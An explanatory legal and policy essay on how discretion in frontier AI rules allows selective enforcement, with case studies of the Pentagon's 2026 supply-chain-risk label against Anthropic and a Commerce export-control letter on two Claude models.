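# Selective Enforcement of Frontier AI Rules and How to Constrain Official Discretion

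## What selective enforcement is and where rules leave room for it

Selective enforcement means applying a rule to one party and not to another in the same position, for reasons that have no basis in the rule. A city that tickets only the cars of the mayor's opponents enforces its parking law selectively, even if all of those cars were parked illegally. Most American law on selective enforcement grew out of criminal prosecutions and business permits. The problem now extends to artificial intelligence because governments have started writing rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and many of those rules depend on an official's judgment about which models are dangerous.

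Discretion is the legal term for the choices a rule leaves to an official about whom to cover, when to act, what to order and whom to exempt. Some discretion is unavoidable because nobody can list in advance every dangerous ability the next model might have, and an official who may act only on listed dangers will eventually be unable to stop an unlisted one. But discretion also lets officials harm companies they dislike or be lenient with those they like.

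### Two developers, one of them a critic

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, have models that score the same on every test of dangerous capability, such as how much help they give with a cyberattack. The law lets an official suspend any model that poses a serious risk to national security. Alder's chief executive has spent the year criticizing the government's military use of AI, while Birch's has kept quiet. The official suspends only Alder's model.

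This could be proper. Perhaps hackers broke into Alder's servers last month and Birch has better security, so the two companies were never in the same position. Perhaps the agency has staff for only one investigation at a time and started with the model that has ten times as many users. The U.S. Supreme Court gave the standard defense of such priority-setting in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). An agency has to judge whether a violation occurred, whether its resources are better used on another one, and whether it is likely to win. It generally cannot pursue every technical violation.

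The official may instead have acted because of the criticism. That is selective enforcement if he would have ignored the same risk in a friendlier company, even if Alder's model did pose a serious risk. A useful test is to ask whether the order would have gone to Birch if Birch's chief executive had made the speeches and Alder's had kept quiet.

The order reads the same whatever the official's reason for issuing it, and the evidence of that reason is in his files or his head. Suspicion can also fall on an honest official, because a developer with a dangerous model and an outspoken chief executive can present any order as revenge. A good safeguard therefore has to be able to clear an honest official as well as catch a dishonest one.

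### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 65 is a rule, while a duty to drive reasonably is a standard, which an officer or a judge has to apply to the facts. A bright-line rule has a trigger, such as a number, that anyone can check without judgment.

The U.S. Supreme Court's 1886 decision in *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* shows how much legal standards differ in the discretion they leave officials. One San Francisco rule banned washing clothes in public laundries between ten at night and six in the morning, and it applied equally to every laundry in the area. Elsewhere, tavern licensing laws required officials to judge whether an applicant was a fit person, which left them discretion but gave them a criterion. The ordinance before the Court let anyone run a laundry in a brick or stone building but required the consent of the city's board of supervisors for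 a wooden one, with no criterion for giving or refusing consent. The Court called this "a naked and arbitrary power". Similarly, a law might let a minister suspend a model that gives real help in building a biological weapon, or it might let him suspend any model, with no criterion. Both laws leave discretion, but only the first gives a court a standard for checking his decision.

Poulin's *Prosecutorial discretion and selective prosecution* opens with the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis's view that the "greatest and most frequent injustice" happens where rules give little guidance and favoritism can influence the decision.

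The case for discretion is that fixed thresholds miss some capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, look at SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and a much smaller model, o1-mini. o1-mini could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold. An official bound by that threshold could have done nothing about o1-mini, even if it had been very good at hacking.

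Bright-line rules also require more judgment than they appear to. Ball and Ramakrishnan list some questions that arise in counting training operations. Does the computing used to generate synthetic training data count? If a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, does the repeated work count twice? If a model keeps learning after its release, does all of its ordinary use count as training? Unless the answers are written down beforehand, an official can answer these questions one way for Alder and another for Birch.

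Numbers go stale as well. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, describe thresholds as often imperfect but necessary, and recommend a mechanism for changing the number and, if need be, for replacing what it measures. Whoever operates that mechanism has some say over who falls under the law. Still, a new number applies to everybody, which makes it a clumsier weapon than an order with one company's name on it. (Clumsier, but usable: with so few developers, a number can land neatly between two of them.)

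### Where discretion enters

Decisions about whom a law covers are an obvious place for selective enforcement. An official who decides whether a law applies to Alder can subject it to all of the law's requirements or none of them.

Timing gets less attention. An order issued the day before a product launch does more damage than the same order a month later, and an investigation that officials never close can scare off customers even without an order. Officials can also choose the remedy, so the same finding about a flaw might lead to a private letter asking for a fix or to a public suspension.

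Favoritism mostly takes the form of exemptions, which deserve as much suspicion as punishments. The opinion in *Yick Wo* describes a Maryland case, *City of Baltimore v. Radecke*, about a carpenter and box-maker who ran a steam engine under a city permit. The permit let the mayor order the engine's removal on six months' notice, for any reason or none. The Maryland court struck the ordinance down. It observed that a notice could ruin the business that received it while neighbors who received none might profit, and that enmity toward the one or favoritism toward the others was easy to conceal.

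The point applies to AI with little change. Frontier developers sell similar products to the same customers, so a waiver for Birch reduces Alder's sales much as a penalty on Alder would. A waiver is also harder to detect, because Birch has no reason to complain about it. If officials favor Birch simply by leaving it alone, Alder has no document to complain about.

An official's discretion at each of these points depends partly on the trigger, the fact or finding that brings a developer or model under a rule. A compute threshold is based on the number of operations used in training, and it leaves discretion in counting the operations and updating the threshold. An evaluation-based trigger depends on a model's results in tests of dangerous capability, which gives discretion to whoever picks the tests and sets the failing score. Designation is an official decision that a named company or model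 falls under a rule. Licensing requires official approval before a developer trains, releases or exports a model, so an official can do harm by not acting. An emergency order suspends or restricts an existing model, usually quickly and often before the developer has had a full hearing. Actual laws combine these approaches. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather base the trigger on the company, for example on its yearly spending on AI research, which avoids the need to measure models.

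### The legal floor in the United States

American law already forbids selective enforcement in several ways, and all of them are hard to use.

The oldest is the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. In *Yick Wo*, the supervisors had refused consent to two Chinese laundrymen and 200 other Chinese applicants but allowed 80 non-Chinese people to run laundries under similar conditions. The city neither denied the difference nor gave a reason for it. The Court held that even a law that is fair on its face violates the Constitution if officials apply it "with an evil eye and an unequal hand", and it freed the two men.

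Few later claimants have had facts like those. The modern test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Armstrong* (1996). Black defendants facing federal crack cocaine charges in California argued that prosecutors had picked them because of their race. Their main evidence was a statement that the defendant was black in all 24 such cases the federal public defender's office closed in 1991. The trial judge ordered the government to explain how it chose whom to charge, but the Supreme Court reversed. It held that a claimant must prove both a discriminatory effect and a discriminatory purpose. To prove the effect, the claimant must show that the government could have prosecuted similarly situated people of another race, known as comparators, and did not. The claimant needs credible evidence of comparators even to see the government's files.

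The Court set the bar this high because it thought prosecutors were better placed than judges to weigh the strength of a case against other priorities, and that forcing them to explain themselves would slow cases down and reveal enforcement strategy. The high bar also rests on the presumption of regularity, which Kranz (2025), in *When Government Gets It Right*, describes as the assumption that the government "follows the rules and tells the truth". The practical objection is that claimants cannot see the prosecutors' files without first producing some of the proof those files contain. Justice Stevens, dissenting in *Armstrong*, agreed that the defendants' evidence was too weak to win the claim or even entitle them to documents, but he thought it was disturbing enough for the trial judge to ask the prosecutors for some response.

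The record since then supports the objection. *Batson v. Armstrong*, a 2022 law review article by Brown, counts perhaps three dozen successful selective-prosecution claims in half a century. In the roughly 35 years it examines most closely, no defendant persuaded a court that racial bias lay behind a charge, though defendants persuaded courts hundreds of times that prosecutors had removed jurors because of race. Brown's explanation is that jury selection happens in open court and charging decisions do not. In nearly all the selective-prosecution claims that succeeded, the pool of people the government might have charged was already public.

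*Armstrong* was a criminal case, but the Court said it was drawing on ordinary equal protection standards, so a company that challenges a regulator for selective enforcement can expect to need comparators too. Frontier AI has very few, since Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American firms at the frontier at between five and ten. Each has its own security record and mix of customers, so a government lawyer can nearly always find some difference between Alder and Birch that might have justified treating them differently. A developer can take some comfort from Brown's finding, though, because everybody knows who the other frontier developers are. If their test results and the agency's dealings with them were also public, Alder might do better than the typical criminal defendant.

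*Armstrong* also left open, in a footnote, whether a claimant needs comparators when officials have directly admitted a discriminatory purpose. The answer could matter a good deal to a company whose regulator publicly voices grievances against it.

### Retaliation

A developer in Alder's position would probably have a better claim under the First Amendment, which forbids retaliation, meaning official punishment for protected speech. Justice Alito set out the usual test in a concurring opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gonzalez v. Trevino* (2024). The plaintiff must first show that it engaged in protected speech and that the speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the official's decision to act against it. The official must then show that he would have done the same thing without the speech. *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*, published by the American Enterprise Institute,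 a think tank, applies the same elements to the suit that the AI developer Anthropic brought over its treatment by the Pentagon in 2026, and adds that the harm must be material.

The test requires no comparators, which is its main advantage in a field of five to ten firms. The Supreme Court requires more in arrest cases, but it has relaxed that requirement. A plaintiff who claims that the police arrested her for her speech must normally prove that they had no probable cause, unless she has objective evidence that similar people who had not spoken out were not arrested. Gonzalez, a Texas city councilwoman, organized a petition against the city manager and was then arrested for removing that petition, a government record. She searched a decade of the county's cases under the same law and found 215 felony indictments, none for similar conduct. A lower court wanted her to name people who had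 mishandled a petition and not been arrested, but the Supreme Court held that demanding "virtually identical and identifiable comparators" went too far. A developer could make the same kind of argument by showing that an agency had never before used a power in this way, although under a new AI law there would be no decade of cases to search.

Courts have applied these protections to regulators. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that federal courts have blocked at least three demands for information issued by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, as likely unconstitutional retaliation.

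Retaliation law protects only speakers, so it does nothing for a quiet company that an official wants to hurt to benefit a rival. The government also wins at the second step whenever it can show that it would have acted anyway. If Alder's model is dangerous, the government may well be able to show that, and it should be able to. Alito worried that accusations about an official's state of mind are "easy to make" and hard to disprove. A driver with an anti-police bumper sticker, for example, could blame the sticker for any traffic stop.

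### Arbitrary decisions and decisions not to act

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can also set aside a federal agency's action that is "arbitrary, capricious, or an abuse of discretion". Courts applying this test examine the agency's reasoning, so a company can win without proving an official's secret motive. The March 2026 ruling for Anthropic, quoted in Techdirt's *Hegseth's War On Anthropic Encounters The First Amendment*, gives contradictory positions, procedural defects and a rushed process after the outcome had been announced as typical warning signs. Even after losing, an agency can often reach the same result with better reasons.

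Courts have applied the arbitrary-and-capricious test often lately. Just Security's *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025) counted 52 findings of arbitrary and capricious conduct in September 2025 and 68 by late November. These figures cover only government losses, not wins. The presumption of regularity has weakened over the same period. By March 2026, Just Security (2026) had collected 90 cases as evidence that judges were growing less willing to take the executive's word. That helps a developer suing now, but it is a reaction to one administration's conduct in court, and a legislator drafting an AI law for the next twenty years would be unwise to count on it.

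The biggest gap in the legal limits on selective enforcement concerns officials who do nothing. In *Heckler v. Chaney*, prisoners sentenced to death in Oklahoma and Texas asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs for lethal injection, which the agency had never approved. It refused, and they sued. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce. It reasoned that agencies need to set priorities, that an agency that declines to act coerces nobody, and that an agency that does act gives a court something to examine.

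Under these doctrines, Alder can challenge the order against it. But it will have great difficulty forcing the agency to treat Birch the same way, as will a member of the public who thinks Birch's model is the dangerous one. Courts therefore leave most favoritism through inaction unchecked.

Under *Heckler*, Congress can overcome the presumption against judicial review of a refusal to enforce by putting guidelines for using the enforcement power in the statute. The Court's example was a labor law under which the Secretary of Labor "shall" investigate a complaint about a union election and "shall" sue if he finds probable cause. Under that wording, a court could review his refusal. A drafter who writes "shall" and lists the conditions gives judges a standard to apply, but also makes the agency pursue cases it might sensibly have dropped. Requiring written exemptions under stated criteria helps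 for a related reason. A written waiver is an act, and the Court distinguished a refusal to enforce from an affirmative approval under clear statutory guidelines, which judges can review.

### Six questions to ask of any regime

Because this minimum is so low, most of the protection has to come from the design of the rule itself. Six questions help assess that design, and they apply equally well to tariffs, broadcasting licenses and AI laws.

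1. *Can a developer know in advance that it is covered?* If it can work this out from public facts, an official has little chance to surprise it, and outsiders can see when he has skipped somebody.

2. *Who decides, and who can give that person orders?* A technical finding is worth less as a safeguard if the person who signs it can lose her job for reaching the wrong one.

3. *Are the criteria and the reasons public?* Brown's history of failed claims suggests that this matters more than the wording of the constitutional test. Some secrecy is legitimate, since a published test for bioweapons knowledge could itself help someone build a weapon, but then somebody outside the agency needs to see the reasons.

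4. *What happens while a dispute is pending?* If an order takes effect at once, a developer can win in court a year later and find its customers gone. If the order has to wait for the court, a dangerous model stays in use for that year.

5. *Who bears the burden of proof, and how fast is review?* In a market where a model can be out of date within months, a slow victory may be worth very little. The burden often decides the case when the evidence about risk is thin, as it frequently is for new models.

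6. *Can the official switch to a substitute power?* A substitute power is a different legal authority that an official can use when the intended one is constrained. Careful limits on an AI licensing law do little for a developer if the same government can cancel its contracts or block its exports instead. Anthropic had to deal with two such powers in 2026, a supply-chain-risk label from the Pentagon and an export-control letter covering two of its Claude models.

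## The Pentagon's supply-chain-risk label for Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic, an American company, a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its Claude models. Congress had created that category to keep saboteurs out of government computer systems. The Pentagon relied on two similar statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It won one case and lost the other on largely the same facts.

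### From contract terms to a blacklist

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts, most of them undisputed, in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude and had no technical means of blocking a forbidden use.

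In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic for a contract clause allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude, and in January Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every AI contract. (The administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to cover. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. He also made his case in a long essay and a newspaper interview.

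On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might instead treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and directed every federal agency to stop using its technology, with up to six months for agencies like the Pentagon to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". He ordered the supply-chain-risk label and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI, Anthropic's main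 rival, had its own deal with the Pentagon, as Huamani reported in *Judge* (2026).

Officials prepared the paperwork afterwards. On Monday, March 2, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating the contract with Amodei, wrote a four-page memo on the risk. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4.

### What the two statutes cover

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (2011) | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (2018) |
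|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Effect on the system | "deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" its use | "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its use |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
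| Result for Anthropic | Won, August 27 | Lost 2–1, September 25 |

Congress passed the older law, § 3252, after a foreign intelligence service got into classified military networks with malware on a USB drive, according to Lawfare, a legal and national security publication. The Pentagon's own 2012 instructions described the threat as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". But neither law's definition of supply-chain risk contains the word "foreign", and both end their list of hostile acts with a catch-all verb. To use § 3252 against a domestic company, an official has to call it an adversary and describe its conduct as subversion. Michael did both, calling Anthropic "a hostile party" and writing that its contract terms amounted to "an operational veto". Section 4713 makes this easier because it covers any person, not only an adversary, and its verb "manipulate" can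 describe innocent conduct.

Most of the safeguards in § 3252 are findings the secretary must make before excluding a company. He must consult procurement officials and find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why he rejected them. Pentagon regulations further require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The statute does not require the secretary to warn the company first. His power covers only sensitive national security systems and the technology that goes into them, so he cannot use it to bar a company from selling to the Treasury or to forbid contractors to buy its products for unrelated work.

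### The government's case

The government had a better argument than the two posts suggest. Everyone, including Lin, accepts that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. At a hearing on July 30, Justice Department lawyers said that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the military cannot evaluate one as it would a piece of hardware. It therefore has to trust whoever trains the model. Anthropic had announced moral objections to some lawful military operations, and officials feared that it might quietly build them into a later version of Claude.

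Michael also cited an Anthropic executive's questioning of Claude's use in a military operation. He said the company had stated in December that the Pentagon would have to call it in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. On this view the danger lay in Anthropic's position, and the Pentagon would have seen it even if Anthropic had refused quietly. The government added that ending its own contracts would not have been enough, because Claude could still come in through subcontractors. And people may die if a court wrongly overrules the Pentagon during a war, while a vendor the Pentagon wrongly drops loses money.

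Much of this weakened once Anthropic could respond. The company gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model after delivery, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before use. Amodei had told the Pentagon before February 27 that Anthropic had no objection to the operation in question. The government eventually conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That concession matters for selective enforcement because it makes opacity a reason to worry about every AI vendor, leaving "trust" as the only ground specific to Anthropic.

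### Judge Lin's rulings

Anthropic sued in California on March 9. On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the two directives and the § 3252 label, but still allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude by lawful means. Her August 27 decision made the result final on four separate grounds.

The first was retaliation under the First Amendment. Michael had written that the risk grew as Anthropic engaged "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press", so the official justification cited the company's speech as a reason. The government then had to show that it would have acted regardless of that speech, and Lin found that it had not done so. The same two limits had been in force for two years without a security complaint, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The government had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever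 the contract said. Lin pointed out that, by this reasoning, Anthropic could not have avoided the punishment by accepting the Pentagon's terms.

Officials' other actions around those dates also weakened their case. The threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Anthropic was indispensable, three days before Hegseth called it a danger. On March 4, the day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." In April senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began deploying it. Lin thought none of this was consistent with a real fear of sabotage. Michael's email fits badly with a memo from two days earlier that called the threat unacceptable, though he may still have hoped that a signed contract would remove the risk.

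Lin held that due process under the Fifth Amendment entitled Anthropic to a warning and a chance to reply before the Pentagon applied the label, except in an emergency, because the label damaged the company's reputation and took away its right to compete for government work. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision, issued nine days earlier, about Hesai, a company the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". A warning would have been useful because Michael's main fear, that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation, rested on a mistake the company could have corrected in a letter.

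The judge held that § 3252 covers covert acts and hacks, and that a vendor does not become an adversary by openly and stubbornly insisting on its terms. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He asserted that no milder measure would work, but nothing in the record addressed one, and his six letters to Congress left out the required discussion of alternatives. Michael, the contract negotiator, had written the risk assessment that the regulations assign to the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that no statute authorized the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic.

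Finally, Lin found the designation arbitrary and capricious. Officials wrote the justification one business day after Hegseth announced the result, and then changed it. On March 17, Michael declared that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only future updates.

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin also ruled against the company on some claims involving agencies that had taken no part or had taken only interim steps.

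### The D.C. Circuit and the position in December 2026

None of this affected the exclusion under § 4713, which only the D.C. Circuit can review. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a three-judge panel refused on April 8 to suspend the exclusion. The panel weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the Pentagon's AI purchases during an active military conflict. It agreed to expedite the case and hear it on May 19.

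On September 25 the panel ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in military systems was a risk covered by the law (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). They also found no constitutional violation.

The D.C. Circuit majority's reasoning depended on its definitions of two verbs, which are given in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a technology trade association that had filed a brief for Anthropic. In the majority's reading, "manipulate" means only to arrange, operate or control skillfully, and "deny" means "to decline to grant or allow". Under those definitions, a contract term forbidding a use can count as a denial, and the question becomes "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does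 it". The statute's text gives this reading some support, because "maliciously" modifies only one verb in the list. A practical argument also supports it, since a commander who loses a capability during an operation is no better off if the supplier meant well.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the same list, together with the legislative history, as aimed at "nefarious actors" who work by deception. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor poses "not only a risk but a certainty of manipulating" a product if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Her reading seems the better one for a law about sabotage. Sellers of commercial software routinely restrict its use, so under the majority's definition the main limit on the power is the Pentagon's view of which restrictions are unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic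 Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words supported a different reading.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government appealed the March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was also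 expected to appeal the August decision. Entering December 2026, Anthropic has defeated the § 3252 label at trial level, but the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under § 4713 remains in force unless the full court intervenes.

### What it cost Anthropic

After February 27, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, immediately suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform, and the State Department told staff to cancel everything with the company "ASAP". More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

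Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defense-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government did not rebut the estimate, though it pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue had grown that spring. Lin reasonably gave those reports little weight because they came after her injunction. The blacklist was in full effect for less than four weeks, so nobody knows what it would have cost. The effects of the September ruling are only starting to appear. According to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome have advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely.

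### The six questions

Anthropic could hardly have known in advance that it would be labeled a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon had cleared it for Top Secret work with the same two limits in its terms, and neither definition of supply-chain risk mentions contract terms. Hegseth made his explicit threat three days before he acted on it. Other contractors now know that a restriction on use can be enough for the label under § 4713, but they cannot tell which restrictions are.

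The secretary decided to apply the label an hour after the president publicly announced the punishment. Congress and the Pentagon had required several other officials to be involved first, but this made little difference. The secretary had already declared his decision "final", and the regulation that should have brought in someone not already involved failed to do so because the negotiator wrote the assessment himself.

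The criteria were public as statutory text, and the reasons became public because Anthropic sued. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit in its brief that it received notice on March 4 but did not receive the § 4713 determination until March 19. Under § 3252, the secretary can also limit disclosure of his determination. If he does, the statute appears to bar court review, although Lawfare describes several ways around the bar. The government put its whole record in this case on the public docket, but a more cautious secretary might not have done so.

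Whether Anthropic had protection while the dispute was pending depended on the court. In California, it had protection 17 days after suing. In Washington, the exclusion stayed in force for the whole case, and the deadline for removing Claude from Pentagon systems, 180 days from early March, passed about three weeks before the panel ruled.

Final judgment took five and a half months in California and six and a half in Washington, D.C., which is quick for litigation but slow for AI. The burden of proof probably mattered more than the speed. In California, it shifted to the government once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a motive for the government's actions, whereas the D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon "more deference" because national security was involved.

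Even the California win depended on unusually candid officials. Lin distinguished a 2026 case in which the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above her, had upheld an executive order that federal unions attacked as retaliation. In that case, the hostile remarks appeared only in talking points that accompanied the order, whereas Hegseth and Trump put their remarks in the orders and Michael put his in the justification. If Michael had written only about opaque models and future updates, and the posts had never appeared, Anthropic would still have had its due process and procedural arguments, but its retaliation claim would have been much weaker.

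Officials already had a substitute power in place, because Hegseth had applied the label under two statutes on the same day, and the second label outlasted the first. He had threatened to use a third statute, the Defense Production Act. The Pentagon can also decline to buy from Anthropic, or from contractors that use its products, without giving the kind of reasons that Lin criticized. The export-control letter followed in June.

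## The export-control letter on two Claude models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter under export-control law. It required a license before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's two strongest models. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it turned both models off for everyone. Commerce lifted the requirement 18 days later in another private letter, again sent only to Anthropic.

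### How an is-informed letter works

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mostly controls exports by publishing lists of the goods, software and technology that companies need a license to send to particular countries. BIS can also privately send one company an is-informed letter, which immediately requires a license for a transaction that the lists leave unrestricted. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) has the usual wording in a clause on thermal cameras, which lets BIS notify an exporter "either individually by specific notice or through amendment" of the regulations.

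BIS can do this without publishing a new rule for two reasons. The regulations that authorize the letters are already public, so in theory BIS is only applying an existing rule to one company. Congress also exempted most export-control work from the Administrative Procedure Act (50 U.S.C. § 4821), so BIS does not have to publish a proposal and take comments on it, as other agencies usually must. The exemption has a sound purpose, because a Chinese weapons laboratory would stock up if BIS had to announce that it was considering blocking sales to it.

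Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Those letters concern specific customers with suspected links to weapons of mass destruction, and public restrictions often follow.

A letter of this kind treats companies unequally because it applies only to the seller that receives it. A competitor can keep selling the same thing until BIS writes to it too or publishes a rule. This matters less in the chip trade, where a letter covers a few buyers and a general rule may follow. But the June letter covered every foreign user of two models, and Commerce withdrew it without making a general rule.

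### Eighteen days in June

Fable 5 is a version of Mythos with additional safeguards, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Anthropic offered Fable to the public and kept Mythos for selected partners. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups helped test Fable's safeguards. Then security researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing but also competes with it, reported a way around them. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble in which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to the Treasury secretary.

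Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a license for access to the models by foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He did name a concern, which was use by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia, according to a Reuters account relayed in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026).

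The shutdown also cut off access to the models for Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that was still evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to organizations listed in an attachment to a second letter, and to the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On June 30 he wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that neither model required a license any longer (quoted in Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic announced that Fable would return worldwide the next day.

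The reported bypass concerned Fable, yet Mythos, which lacks Fable's extra safeguards, came back first. That order makes sense if Commerce cared mainly about who the users were, since the approved organizations operate and defend critical infrastructure. But the approved list also gave officials a say over Anthropic's customers. A security firm left off it had to compete with firms that were on it, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

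### The two legal grounds

Lutnick first cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind most American controls on civilian technology. It directs the commerce secretary to control emerging and foundational technologies and expressly allows him to do so "by informing a person that a license is required". But section 4817 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* limits this power to technology the government has identified through a process set out in the same section. That process must involve several departments, including Defense, Energy and State, draw on public and classified information, and include a period for public comment.

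Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick on June 18 whether Commerce had gone through that process. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had preceded the letter and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler was describing is-informed letters in general, and he is probably right about most of them. But Section 4817 has its own precondition, so Lutnick's first ground looks weak unless an earlier round of the process had already covered models like these.

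The same section bars the secretary from controlling material protected by the Berman Amendment, a provision of the emergency-powers law that keeps the president from restricting trade in informational materials such as books and films. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the amendment as a limit that export regulations lack. That may be true of the regulations as a whole, but section 4817, one of the two provisions Lutnick cited, includes the limit by cross-reference. Whether a model or its answers count as informational materials is an open question.

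The second ground was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, part of a control that Commerce created in January 2021 to keep American products from foreign military intelligence. BIS may require a license when it finds an unacceptable risk that someone will divert a product to military-intelligence users in listed countries. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela. Military-intelligence users in those countries would obviously be interested in a model that is very good at finding software flaws. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that public evidence supported a finding of risk, but objects that BIS had never used this ground to require a license for every foreign person in every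 country.

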